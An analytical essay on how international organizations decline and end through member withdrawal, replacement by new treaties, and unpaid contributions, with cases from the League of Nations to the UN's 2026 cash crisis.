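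By some calculations, about 90 percent of threats to leave an international organization never lead to an exit. These include both threats that won concessions and bluffs that the other members ignored, so the figure doesn't measure how often threats succeed. It may also be too high for regional organizations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats and over 50 exits from regional organizations since 1945. Unless many of those states left without warning, governments carried out well over a tenth of their threats.

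Threatening to leave an international organization seems to achieve more than leaving. Exit alone rarely leads to deep reform, and a state that leaves loses some of its standing. Political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) finds, in a chapter on economic organizations, that the material losses are small on average. One likely reason is that governments mostly leave organizations when they have little to lose by leaving.

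Many states that withdraw later return: 40 percent in the 2024 study of withdrawals and organizational death, and about half in the 2026 brief. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and its third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. When it rejoined in 2003, it cited UNESCO's budget cuts and better hiring, but it also wanted international support for the war in Iraq. In 2023 it wanted to limit China's influence over global standards. Because states can return for reasons like these, a return does not show that the exit worked.

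### Whether exits kill organizations

The 2024 study, which leaves out replacements and mergers, covers 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. Of the 136 that died, only 7 percent, or about ten, had ever lost a member through withdrawal. Even if the news archives missed several exits, withdrawal cannot have been a common cause of death. Members of failing organizations more often stop attending.

International organizations died after 13 percent of withdrawals, often many years later. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, put the figure at 16 percent and included CENTO and the Group of Three. The published article leaves out both because, in those cases, the members' exits and the organization's death were the same event.

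The article also uses Cox models to estimate how an exit announced in one year changes the risk of death in the next. The models control for region, mandate, size and the world wars. The hazard ratios below come from the published coefficients.

| Exit announced in the previous year | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| By any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| For each additional member leaving | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
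| For each additional 10 percent of the membership leaving | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| By a founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| By an economically powerful member | Effectively 0 | Not meaningful |

The first three ratios do not differ significantly from 1. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read this as support for their view that ordinary exits do no harm, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. They are compatible with an exit cutting the risk of death by more than half or raising it sixfold. The intervals are wide because organizations rarely die. About 0.7 percent die in a given year, and withdrawals occurred in 252 combinations of organization and year, so one would expect fewer than two deaths in the following years if exits had no effect. Even a sixfold increase would leave the yearly risk below 5 percent.

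The estimated risk when a third of the members leave fell from about three times the normal risk in the draft to about double in the article, where the interval runs from roughly a third of the normal risk to more than eleven times. Dropping CENTO, which lost three-quarters of its members at once, probably explains much of the change. Large departures may well be dangerous, but there have been too few to tell. The largest one remaining in the data did no lasting damage. In 2004, 63 percent of the members of the Central European Free Trade Agreement left to join the European Union, and Balkan states and Moldova soon took their places.

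Only the exit of a founding member appears to raise an organization's risk of death. The article attributes this to founders carrying the organization's original vision and legitimacy, so that other members take their departure as a signal. But the data include 74 such exits, so the estimate probably depends on two or three deaths. It also loses statistical significance when the models use the date an exit took effect rather than the date it was announced. The article suggests that members may already have adapted by then, but an estimate based on so few deaths could also change by chance.

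The case histories suggest that founders' exits are often a symptom of an organization's troubles. Former French colonies founded OCAM, an African economic organization, in 1961. Mauritania left in 1965, partly over the admission of new members, and three more founders left in 1974. Members disagreed about how close to stay to France and what the organization was for. OCAM died in 1985, seven years after its last recorded exit. These disagreements probably caused both the exits and the organization's death, according to the article.

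### When a powerful member leaves

Organizations seem to be safer after a powerful member leaves, which is the most surprising result in the table. In the article, a state counts as powerful if its economy is among the organization's three largest or in the top fifth. According to the article, such an exit may shock the remaining members into reform, or free them from a member that was blocking everything.

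The statistical evidence that organizations are less likely to die in the year after a powerful member leaves is very weak. The coefficient is nominally highly significant, but its value is −37, which means a hazard ratio of practically zero. Software produces a number like that when no deaths occurred in the group. There were about 100 such exits. At the normal death rate, about 0.7 deaths would be expected in the following year, so the chance of seeing none is about one in two even if exits have no effect.

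Of the 51 organizations in the study that a powerful state left, five (10 percent) eventually died, compared with 26 percent of all organizations studied. But long-lived organizations are bound to be common among the 51, because they have had more time to lose a powerful member. Three of the five that died dealt with a single commodity each. One of them, the International Bauxite Association, lost Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, and later dissolved.

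The article also reports that organizations do better when a state that left returns. Part of this pattern is automatic, since no state can rejoin an organization that has died.

Selection also complicates the evidence on whether institutions survive withdrawal. *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2025) argues that the United States leaves institutions it dislikes only where it has little power to shape or block decisions. It has criticized the World Bank and obstructed the World Trade Organization but stayed in both. It left the UN Human Rights Council, where it could not prevent majority votes against Israel. American influence often comes from an institution's dependence on American money, so the institutions it leaves will tend to be those that need that money less. Their survival is weak evidence of what would happen to the World Bank without the United States.

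Heinkelmann-Wild also found that, in 110 cases in which the United States withdrew its support, 32 institutions remained stable (29 percent), 62 survived but decayed (56 percent) and 16 failed (14 percent). Counting only the failures would miss the decay, which was the most common outcome. The cases include treaties as well as organizations, and the United States sometimes cut all its funding or failed to ratify an agreement instead of formally leaving.

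*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021), an earlier version of the same research, classed 65 percent of 115 cases as resilient, including 40 of the 50 involving organizations. It compared membership, commitment and activity before and after the exit. The two versions cover similar periods, so the drop to 29 percent in the later version probably reflects a stricter standard more than new events.

The 2021 version also tested what helps institutions cope. Detailed rules and a large, independent staff raised the probability of resilience by 38 percentage points, and each additional strong state among the remaining members raised it by 2.5 points. The probability fell by 29 points if the problem was hard to solve without the United States, or if the United States undermined the institution from outside. A formal exit was not significantly more damaging than a complete funding cut or a failure to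 ratify. These estimates are more plausible than the idea that a powerful state's departure is good for an organization. Survival seems to depend on whether others can do what the departing state did.

### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States announced its exit from the WHO, and in February President Trump ordered a review of every international organization the country belonged to. The review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes as a withdrawal from 66 international organizations. The official text, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. Most of the 66 are not organizations that a state can leave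 in the legal sense.

| Kind of body | Examples from the list | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with member states | International Tropical Timber Organization, International Lead and Zinc Study Group | Ending membership |
| Treaty | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Ending participation, and formal notice to stop being a party |
| Parts of the UN | Department of Economic and Social Affairs, UN Population Fund | Ending participation or funding |
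| Forums and coalitions | Global Counterterrorism Forum, Freedom Online Coalition | No longer taking part |

The memorandum defines withdrawal from any of the UN bodies as ceasing to participate or pay, as far as the law allows. Some of these bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of formal international organizations on the US withdrawal list, out of about 90 to which the United States belongs. That count seems low, since the International Renewable Energy Agency, for example, is on the list and has a founding treaty, a secretariat and a regular assembly of members. But the United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, as Heinkelmann-Wild's argument would predict.

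Even a handful of exits under a single order is a lot by past standards. The United States withdrew from only twelve organizations between 1919 and 2011. It later rejoined six, and none of the twelve died. Heinkelmann-Wild's *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen*, which also counts treaties and funding cuts, finds 166 cases between 1945 and 2024. Nineteen of these fell in Trump's first term, slightly fewer than in Bill Clinton's second or George W. Bush's first.

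The US exit from the WHO took effect in January 2026, and its exit from UNESCO follows at the end of December. The memorandum sets no dates for leaving the 66 organizations and only orders withdrawal "as soon as possible". If an organization requires a year's notice, the US could not leave before January 2027, even if it gave notice on the day of the order. In March 2026, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas still described these exits as plans, some of which might never happen, and they named no organization that had closed.

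The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, one of the organizations on the list, has only three members: Canada, Mexico and the United States. If the American exit takes effect, the commission will have fewer than the three members required by the definition of an international organization. It would then count as dead, even if Canada and Mexico keep its office open.

Larger organizations are more likely to shrink than to close when a member leaves, since they lose its money too. Heinkelmann-Wild explained in LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test* (2025) that a US withdrawal should hurt UNESCO less than before, because the United States now provides about 8 percent of its budget, down from over 20. He added that European governments often took over the US leadership role in Trump's first term but have done less this time, because they are spending more on defence,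 face stronger populist parties at home and fear provoking Washington.

American negotiators took part in talks on the WHO's pandemic treaty until January 2025, and governments adopted it only four months later, so most of the bargaining happened before the Americans left. This weakens von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's suggestion that the remaining members may have found it easier to agree on the treaty without the United States.

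Past withdrawals are an uncertain guide to what happens next. Most were single exits, after which other members could fill the gap, but the American withdrawal order affects dozens of organizations that will be asking the same few governments for help. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) also cautions that future exits may not follow the historical pattern.

### Three founders leave ECOWAS

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS, the West African bloc, in January 2025. ECOWAS had suspended all three after military coups, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the governments withdrew partly to save face. The military rulers could have ended the suspensions by giving up power, but they did not want to, so the withdrawal was not an ordinary attempt to bargain for better terms.

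Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger were all founding members of ECOWAS, and together they made up a fifth of its membership. If the estimated effect of losing founders is right, their exit made ECOWAS about five times as likely to die in the following year. For the average organization, that would mean a risk of a little under 4 percent. The risk for ECOWAS was probably lower because it is large and fifty years old. It had also lost another founder, Mauritania, in 2000. Nigeria, by far its largest economy, is still a member.

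In their case studies, Panke and colleagues found that regional organizations often strengthen their institutions when members leave or threaten to leave. The twelve remaining members of ECOWAS may find it easier to agree on rules against coups now that the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have left. But those rules no longer bind the three governments that had broken them, and ECOWAS has lost most of its influence over a region where its members face armed insurgencies. The three countries now cooperate through their own body, the Alliance of Sahel States.

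## Replacement by a new organization

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger set up a new body and left ECOWAS standing. Governments can also set up a new organization in order to close the old one. On 1 January 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments had negotiated trade rules since the 1940s. Of the GATT's 128 members, 76 joined the WTO directly and another 36 within a year, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier (2024), in *To reform or to replace?*

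Replacement is easy to confuse with other changes that members can make.

| Change | What members do | What happens to the old organization | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Change the name or headquarters and little else | It continues | Organization of American States, 1948 |
| Reform | Amend the founding treaty | It continues | New voting shares at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), agreed in 2010 |
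| Replacement | Close it as a new treaty takes effect | It ends, and a new one takes over most of its work | African Union, 2002 |
| Merger or absorption | Combine it with another organization | It ends as a separate body | European Space Agency, 1975 |
| Rivalry | Create a competitor and transfer nothing | It continues but may fade | Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |

Lawyers decide whether the old body survives by asking how much its membership and mandate have changed and by looking for a document that connects it to the new one. The strictest test is whether the new founding treaty mentions the old organization, and few replacements pass it. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) does not mention the International Office of Public Hygiene, which had overseen quarantine rules since 1907. But the conference that adopted the constitution on 22 July 1946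 also adopted a protocol that day giving the Office's duties to the WHO. The Correlates of War list counts the Office as dead, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset counts it as replaced. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, found that such datasets disagree about what followed an organization's end in a fifth of all cases.

Governments often have reasons to avoid formally linking a new organization to the one it replaces. If the two have different members, a transfer raises awkward questions about who owns the buildings and who owes the pensions. Governments may also not want the new organization to be associated with a deadlocked or discredited body. The legal record therefore probably understates continuity most where the old organization ended badly.

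### Three endings, two or none

The number of endings depends on the counting rule, as the Central Asian economic organizations show. Governments went through four of them between 1994 and 2015. Counting each change as an ending gives three. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts two, because she treats the 2001 change as a renaming. Dijkstra and Debre leave out absorbed and replaced organizations, so their rule would give none.

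Even the renaming of the Central Asian Economic Community may have been more than a change of name. Its new name, the Central Asian Cooperation Organization, suggests a wider mandate, which is one kind of change that lawyers count as real. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan stayed out of the last of the four, the Eurasian Economic Union, so whether cooperation continued after 2015 depends on the country.

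### Why governments replace what they could reform

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal expected governments to replace an organization only as a last resort, because starting again takes a lot of resources. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier argue that replacement is often easier. They count about sixty organizations since 1900 that directly took over a predecessor's members and core functions.

Amending a treaty usually requires unanimity or a large majority, so a few members can block an amendment or demand concessions in return for their votes. A smaller group can instead negotiate a new treaty outside the organization and offer it to the other members one at a time. A state that objects can decline to sign, but it cannot stop the others from going ahead.

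Suppose that an organization has 40 members and needs 30 votes to amend its treaty. If 28 want a change, the other 12 can block it. But if a new organization would be worth having with as few as 25 members, the 28 can create one and close the old one. The other 12 must then join on the new terms or go without. The plan is much riskier if only ten governments support it, because they have to persuade 15 more, each of which may wait to see whether others join or ask for something in return.

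The full argument starts with an organization that has two camps. The leaders set the terms and keep most of the benefits, while the followers get barely enough to make membership worthwhile. Then an unexpected change makes the deal worse for one camp. If it is the followers, they begin to stall, invoke escape clauses or take the issue to another forum. Once this hurts the leaders enough, they have a reason to negotiate. If each camp is internally united, the two can agree on a reform. If one is divided and the other contains a strong, cohesive group, that group will create a replacement. If neither has such a group, the organization stays as it is or dissolves.

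The theory applies only where a single large organization works much better than two competing ones. Otherwise unhappy members could simply open a rival.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier give three examples of replacement and one of an organization that members reformed. The International Vine and Wine Office, founded in 1924, had rules that favoured European producers. It tied a wine's classification to its place of origin and banned oak chips, which winemakers elsewhere used. By the 1990s the newer wine-producing countries wanted change but disagreed about how much. Chile and Australia were willing to compromise because they needed access to European markets, while the United States and the United Kingdom, a major importer, held out for far-reaching deregulation. In June 2000 France convened 36 of the 47 members without waiting for the rest, and 35 countries signed a new treaty in April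 2001. To join, a government had to agree to end the 1924 treaty. The newer producers got more votes and a veto over production standards, and the Europeans kept their rules on origin.

Sugar-exporting countries discontented with the existing international agreement organized through a UN trade body, wrote a replacement, and secured it in 1968. The new agreement could take effect with 60 percent of exporters' votes and 50 percent of importers' votes, whereas reforming the old one would have taken 75 percent. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier conclude that the lower threshold removed the rich importers' veto. But the United States and the United Kingdom had originally held 76 percent of importers' votes between them. If those shares still applied, the two countries could together have blocked the new agreement too. The United Kingdom joined and the United States refused, so their disagreement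 probably mattered more than the threshold.

The WTO's replacement of GATT was the harshest of the three. In the 1970s GATT members had negotiated side agreements that each country could sign or ignore, and developing countries got the benefits without taking on the obligations. In the next round the United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada put everything into one package, including new rules on services and intellectual property. After joining the WTO they withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations to any GATT member that had not joined. Many governments accepted rules they would have blocked in an ordinary vote, because refusing meant losing access to the largest markets.

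At the IMF, by comparison, European members long resisted giving up voting power, until the eurozone crisis made them need a larger Fund. In 2010 they agreed to shift 6.2 percent of the shares, mostly to China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea.

Four cases are thin support, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier do not present them as a full test. They chose three because these ended in replacement, and there is no comprehensive dataset of reforms to compare them with. They also use "united" loosely. In the trade case, they first describe both camps as divided, then treat the four richest economies as a united group once they act together. The United States stayed outside the new wine organization, but a bilateral deal with the European Community in 2006 restored its access to European markets, which suggests that a state that large can sometimes refuse the replacement and still get most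 of what it wanted.

The mechanism is convincing, and it fits Debre and Dijkstra's finding that replacement is more common among members that vote differently at the UN. It also weakens the idea that high start-up costs protect an existing organization, because they do so only while reform remains possible.

### The League of Nations

The victors of the First World War founded the League in 1919 to keep the peace through collective security, under which members would act together against an aggressor. Dijkstra and Debre list it with 57 members. The United States never joined because the Senate did not ratify the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League's founding agreement.

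The League lost most of the other great powers in the 1930s. Japan withdrew in 1933 over its conflict with China in Manchuria, and Nazi Germany left the same year. Italy followed in 1937 after the League sided with Ethiopia against it. In 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, which left France and the United Kingdom as the only permanent members of its Council. Even they had preferred to deal with Italy directly during the Ethiopian crisis, because they wanted its help against Germany.

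The League barely survived the war. By mid-1940 Axis-controlled territory surrounded Geneva, and neutral Switzerland did not want to be seen helping an organization so close to the Allies. The secretariat had already shrunk. Some officials stayed under Sean Lester, who had replaced Joseph Avenol as secretary-general, and others moved to Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington. They tried to defend the League's record in a 1944 report, but had little influence on the organization that replaced it. When League representatives arrived at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drew up the UN Charter, they found that nobody had assigned them seats.

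The Soviet Union was openly hostile to the League, which had expelled it. The US government could have joined the League only by asking the Senate to accept an agreement it had already rejected. Other governments also wanted the UN to start without the League's reputation for failure. These objections help explain why the effort of negotiating a new treaty deterred nobody. Reforming the League to satisfy Washington and Moscow would also have required a new bargain with both, so keeping it would have saved little effort. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier's theory deals with quarrels between members, but the two most powerful states behind the UN were not members of the League.

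At the League of Nations' last Assembly, in Geneva in 1946, the British statesman Robert Cecil said, "The League is dead, long live the United Nations." The UN took over the League's offices, furniture, library, archives and some of its capital, and the League's headquarters, the Palais des Nations, became the UN's second seat. The UN's Economic and Social Council was based on a League report from 1939. About 200 League officials later worked for the UN, more than the 158 in Dijkstra and Debre's data, which presumably omit people who had left Geneva earlier.

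Scholars disagree on how to classify the end of the League of Nations. The UN Charter does not mention the League, but the resolution that dissolved the League refers to the UN. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni uses the League as an example of replacement in her 2018 article, yet Dijkstra and colleagues report that her dataset codes it as dead. The Correlates of War list codes it as replaced. Dijkstra and Debre changed this to dead in 2022, but a year later they and Heinkelmann-Wild classified the League as an organization that partly survived.

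### Copyright and European defence

Rivalry can also end in a takeover. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that this happened to the International Copyright Organization. By her account, it began in 1952 under the Universal Copyright Convention, which governments negotiated within UNESCO as an alternative to the Berne Convention of 1886. Many developing countries thought the Berne rules favoured book-exporting countries. She calls the organization's end in 1971 an unlikely death because it had 14 members on four continents and dealt with a fairly technical subject in a calm period.

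She attributes this to decolonization, which had made copyright political. New states wanted cheaper access to textbooks and scientific works. A 1967 protocol let them opt out of some protections for ten years, but many rich countries refused to sign it, and developing countries still had no help with royalties. Conferences in 1971 revised both conventions. She says the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) then took charge of both and inherited the staff structure and assets of the older Berne bureau, while the younger organization closed.

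This death was less surprising than it sounds, because organizations that survived the decade after 1968 had 28 members on average, twice as many as this one. The case is also doubtful. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier date WIPO's takeover of the Berne bureau to 1970, before the conferences that supposedly created WIPO. The Universal Copyright Convention provided for an intergovernmental committee rather than a full organization, and UNESCO continued to administer the convention after 1971. It is safer to read the episode as competition between two treaties in which the older one prevailed.

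The Western European Union (WEU) grew out of a defence treaty that France, the United Kingdom and the Benelux countries signed in 1948. It lay largely dormant during the Cold War because NATO had taken over its role. In the 1990s the European Union used it to carry out a first joint defence policy, including small missions in the Western Balkans. In 1999 EU leaders decided that the EU would do this work itself, at which point the WEU would have "completed its purpose". The WEU closed twelve years later, in 2011.

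The EU took over the Western European Union's crisis-management tasks, then its cooperation on armaments and finally its promise of mutual defence. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, the EU kept only two of the organization's agencies, a satellite centre and a research institute, and only three secretariat officials moved to the EU. EU rules required open competition for jobs, and some EU members were neutral states that could not simply take over an alliance. After the EU's Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the United Kingdom announced it would leave the Western European Union. The remaining members made arrangements for the pensions and classified archives, and dissolved the organization in June 2011.

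Dijkstra and Debre attribute the death of the Western European Union to a competing organization, which is a little misleading. All its members also belonged to the EU, so the same governments ran both and chose which one would do the work.

### Is replacement death?

Dijkstra and colleagues try to avoid a yes-or-no answer by scoring what survived. For legal and institutional continuity, an organization gets one point each if another body takes over its functions, copies its structure or refers to it in legal documents. For assets, it gets one point if some property passes on, another if a substantial share of the staff does, and a third if everything transfers automatically.

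| Organization | Main body that followed | Legal and institutional continuity | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | WTO | 3 | 3 |
| Organization of African Unity | African Union | 3 | 3 |
| International Refugee Organization | UN High Commissioner for Refugees | 2 | 1 |
| Western European Union | European Union | 2 | 1 |
| International Institute of Agriculture | Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | 1 | 1 |
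| Warsaw Pact | None | 0 | 0 |

A new organization may have little continuity with the one it replaces, as was the case with the FAO and the agricultural institute in Rome. The institute stopped work around 1939, discredited by its links to Mussolini's government. The Allies planned the FAO in Washington without the institute's officials, and the FAO's constitution did not mention it. However, the FAO took on similar functions and received the institute's library and archives. In 1951 the FAO moved to Rome after Italy offered it a building on generous terms, although two-thirds of its staff refused to go.

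Of 26 major organizations that ended, Dijkstra and colleagues find that other bodies fully replaced nine and partly carried on twelve. Members dismantled only five: the Warsaw Pact, Comecon, the Rhineland High Commission, the Commonwealth Air Transport Council and a Central American research institute. Two of the nine should not be on the list, because Euratom still exists and the OEEC kept its legal personality when it became the OECD. Without them, something survived in 19 of 24 cases, which is still about four in five. (The study also drops the commission on lists of diseases as non-governmental, which reduces the corrected count of major deaths from 18 to 17.)

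That share is probably too high for organizations in general, because large ones leave more behind and a single point is enough to count as an afterlife. Replacements and mergers make up less than half of all the deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Still, a count of dead organizations clearly exaggerates how often governments stop cooperating.

If death means the end of the legal body, the League, the GATT and the Western European Union all died. If it requires that nobody takes over the work, only the Warsaw Pact in the table qualifies. The difference matters to someone who wants an organization's power to end. A campaigner who wanted world trade rules abolished would have succeeded by the first definition in 1995, when the WTO replaced the GATT, but would have been worse off, because the WTO's rules covered more subjects and bound more countries to all of them.

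Stripping an organization of its assets does not guarantee the second kind of death. UNESCO took over the functions of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics and received little more than a few boxes of archives. In most of the dismantled organizations, the leading state had weakened or lost interest, so nobody with enough resources wanted the work to continue. As long as a state or group with enough resources does want it to continue, a veto inside the old organization gives objecting members limited protection, because the others can write a new treaty without them.

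Replacement can also reduce an organization's power, if the drafters of the new treaty want that. The OECD relies more on advice than the OEEC did, and the 1968 sugar agreement cut the British share of the vote. An opponent of the old organization therefore has to watch which powers the new treaty keeps and who will control them. Helping to draft that treaty may achieve more than voting to close the old organization.

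## Lack of money

A government can stop paying an international organization more easily than it can close, replace or leave it. Governments have to agree before they can close or replace an organization, and a member that wants to leave has to give notice. A member that stops paying keeps its seat and, for a while at least, its vote, and the secretariat can do little except send reminders.

### Where the money comes from

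Most international organizations depend mainly on assessed contributions. At the UN, the General Assembly sets each member's share, based largely on the size of its economy. The United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget, which pays for the UN's everyday work, while China owes 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), a summary of a report by the US Congress's research service. The United States also owes 26.15 percent of the separate peacekeeping budget, but a 1994 US law caps those payments at 25 percent. Unless Congress raises the cap, the country falls further behind even when it pays everything the law allows.

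Voluntary contributions come on top of membership dues, and a donor can stop giving them without breaking any treaty. The WHO and UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV, get most of their money from such contributions. Many donors also earmark their gifts, restricting the money to a project, country or disease of their choice. An organization can therefore have well-funded projects and still be unable to pay its accountants and translators.

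A few organizations earn their own income. WIPO, for example, covers most of its costs with fees for international patent applications. Development banks borrow on financial markets, but few other organizations can. The UN fills gaps in its regular budget from its own reserves.

### When a member with 22 percent stops paying

Suppose an organization has a budget of $100 million a year, of which $70 million goes on salaries, and a reserve of $10 million. One member, which owes 22 percent of the budget, stops paying, while the others pay in full and on time. In the first year the organization collects $78 million, uses up its reserve and spends $88 million. From the second year it has $78 million a year, which still covers salaries but leaves $8 million for everything else instead of $30 million.

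Under the UN's traditional financial rules, the result would be much worse. Those rules treat unspent money as a surplus and credit it against the members' future bills, even if the organization never received it, according to a United Nations press release of October 2025. In the example, the $12 million missing in the first year becomes a credit. The members that paid get 78 percent of it, or $9.4 million, so they pay only $68.6 million in the second year, which is less than the salaries. The member that paid nothing gets $2.6 million off its debt.

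| Year | Spending without credits ($m) | Spending with credits ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 78 | 69 |
| 3 | 78 | 54 |
| 4 | 78 | 42 |

If nothing else changes, spending under the credit rule falls by 22 percent every year. Real budgets don't shrink this regularly, because credits take longer to arrive and members adjust the budget. But the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the organization would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13 percent of the 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

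Cutting the budget does not solve the problem either. If the members in the example reduce it from $100 million to $78 million, their bills fall too, and the organization collects only $61 million. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an opinion piece by Jose Navarro, similarly objects that the UN's recent cuts reduce spending when the problem is that members don't pay. In the example, the other members would each have to pay 28 percent more to keep the full $100 million budget.

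The quickest way to save money is usually to leave posts empty. With fewer staff, the secretariat prepares fewer documents, and meetings become shorter or rarer. Ministers have little reason to travel to a meeting where nothing is ready for a decision, so they send junior officials who cannot commit their governments. The meetings then achieve less, which gives members even less reason to pay. If members eventually stop meeting, the organization will count as dead ten years later, although nobody decided to end it.

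This sequence is plausible, but the cases described so far show only parts of it. CARICOM had unfilled senior posts and delegates without authority, but Gray traces its staffing problems to conditions in Georgetown rather than to unpaid dues. The secretariat for drug names ran out of money and stopped work, but that happened during the First World War, when its staff could hardly travel anyway.

### Cause or symptom

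Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that some organizations became inactive because they ran out of money or because nobody wanted what they offered any more. These causes are hard to tell apart, because a government that no longer values an organization may well stop paying its dues first. In that case, the organization declines for lack of money because it has lost support.

The payer's motive is probably the best evidence. If a government misses its payments to every organization during a debt crisis at home, the missed payments have little to do with its view of any one of them. If it pays the others and singles one out, it has probably lost interest or wants concessions. The American cap on peacekeeping payments is a mixed case. Congress set the cap in 1994 but later raised it several times for limited periods, which let the United States pay in full. Congress has declined to raise it since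 the 2017 fiscal year, so the debt it adds reflects recent decisions as well as an old law.

The order of events also helps distinguish a shortage of money from a loss of members' support. If support falls first, ministers would probably stop attending and governments would stop proposing work while members still paid their dues. If money runs short first, attendance would probably hold up until staff vacancies began to disrupt meetings. A researcher could also look at what happens after the money returns. An organization that only lacked money should fill its posts and resume its work, while one that had lost its members' support would still have little to do.

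No study has run such a test on all organizations since 1815, because nobody has collected their budgets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considered one for her 2018 article, wondering whether bigger budgets make organizations more robust or whether small ones let some survive "under the radar". She left budgets out because comparing nineteenth-century budgets with modern ones would be "relatively meaningless".

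That is a good reason not to compare sums of money, but researchers could still compare the share of dues that members paid on time, which means much the same in 1890 as in 2020. Someone would have to calculate it from the accounts of hundreds of organizations, and the accounts are likely to be worst for the ones that failed. Until someone does, her suggestion that a lack of funds killed technical bodies in the Depression remains a guess.

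### The International Bureau of Education

Two of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's case studies offer a rough historical test of how a lack of money affects international organizations. The International Bureau of Education began in 1925 as a private body in Geneva and became an international organization in 1929. It collected information on school systems and, from 1934, held a yearly conference on education. Its budget and staff were always small.

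The Second World War made the conference impossible, and money grew scarce. The secretariat set up a service that sent books to prisoners of war, and in 1940 it began to issue postage stamps to pay for it. By the end of the war, the service had distributed more than 600,000 books and organized "internment universities" in many of the camps, and the Bureau's membership had risen from 15 in 1939 to 20. The Bureau then helped UNESCO develop its education programmes, and it joined UNESCO in 1969 while keeping much of its independence.

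Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes the Bureau's survival partly to its low dependence on government money. The stamps paid for one service, however, and she does not make clear how much of the Bureau's other work they supported. She also credits its neutrality and expertise, which gave governments a reason to keep it. In 1963, for instance, its directors refused to exclude Portugal from the conference over Portugal's colonial policy, arguing that the Bureau was a technical body. The Bureau survived the war short of money but with its members' support, which suggests that a shortage need not be fatal to an organization with such support.

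### The European Commission for the Danube

The Danube commission had its own police, courts and ships, and it could set binding rules for the river without asking its members. It also had more financial independence than almost any other international organization has had. In 1866 it borrowed against its tolls to avoid bankruptcy. When the Depression sharply reduced river trade and the commission's income in the 1930s, private loans kept it solvent.

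It survived both financial crises but ended because Germany and then the Soviet Union gained control of the river. Sources disagree on when it ended, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's two articles alone give four possible dates.

| Year | What happened | Problem with the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Germany left the river commissions of the Versailles settlement | Germany was not a member of this commission |
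| 1939 | Western control of the river was collapsing | Nobody dissolved the commission that year |
| 1940 | Germany declared it dissolved | One state had no right to dissolve it |
| 1948 | A Soviet-led conference adopted a new Danube convention | The commission was no longer operating |

The date of 1936 probably comes from confusing the European Commission with the International Commission of the Danube, which the peace settlement after the First World War had created for the river further upstream. Germany left the International Commission in 1936. It could not have left the European Commission then, because the Allies had already removed it after the war.

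Eilstrup-Sangiovanni dates the end of the commission to 1939. Her 2018 article attributes it to the growth of Russian power, but the Soviet Union only reached the Danube in 1940. A better reason for the 1939 date may be that Romania was then taking over most of the commission's powers, under an agreement signed at Sinaia in 1938. In 1948 Britain, France and the United States tried to restore free navigation under a revised commission. The Soviet Union, which controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river, refused. So 1939 or 1940 is a reasonable date for the end of the commission's work, though a chance of reviving it remained until 1948.

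Tolls and loans protected the commission from a shortage of money but not from losing control of the Danube. This funding was also less independent than it seemed, because whoever controlled the river could stop the ships that paid the tolls.

The two cases suggest that money matters less than whether the states with power over an organization want it to exist. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni chose the Bureau as a typical survivor and the commission as a typical death, not to test the effect of money. A better test would be an organization that most of its members wanted but that closed because it could not pay its staff.

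### The UN's cash crisis

The UN could have become such a case in 2026. In May, its head of management said that cash for the regular budget would last until mid-August, according to a UN press release. At the start of July, Ramanathan said it would last until the end of August. The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reported that he promised to get the UN through September's annual meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

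Late payment was part of the problem. Only 119 of the 193 members had paid by then, and China still owed about $430 million of its $635 million for the year. Even if the rest pay in full by December, the UN can run short of cash before then because it has to pay salaries every month.

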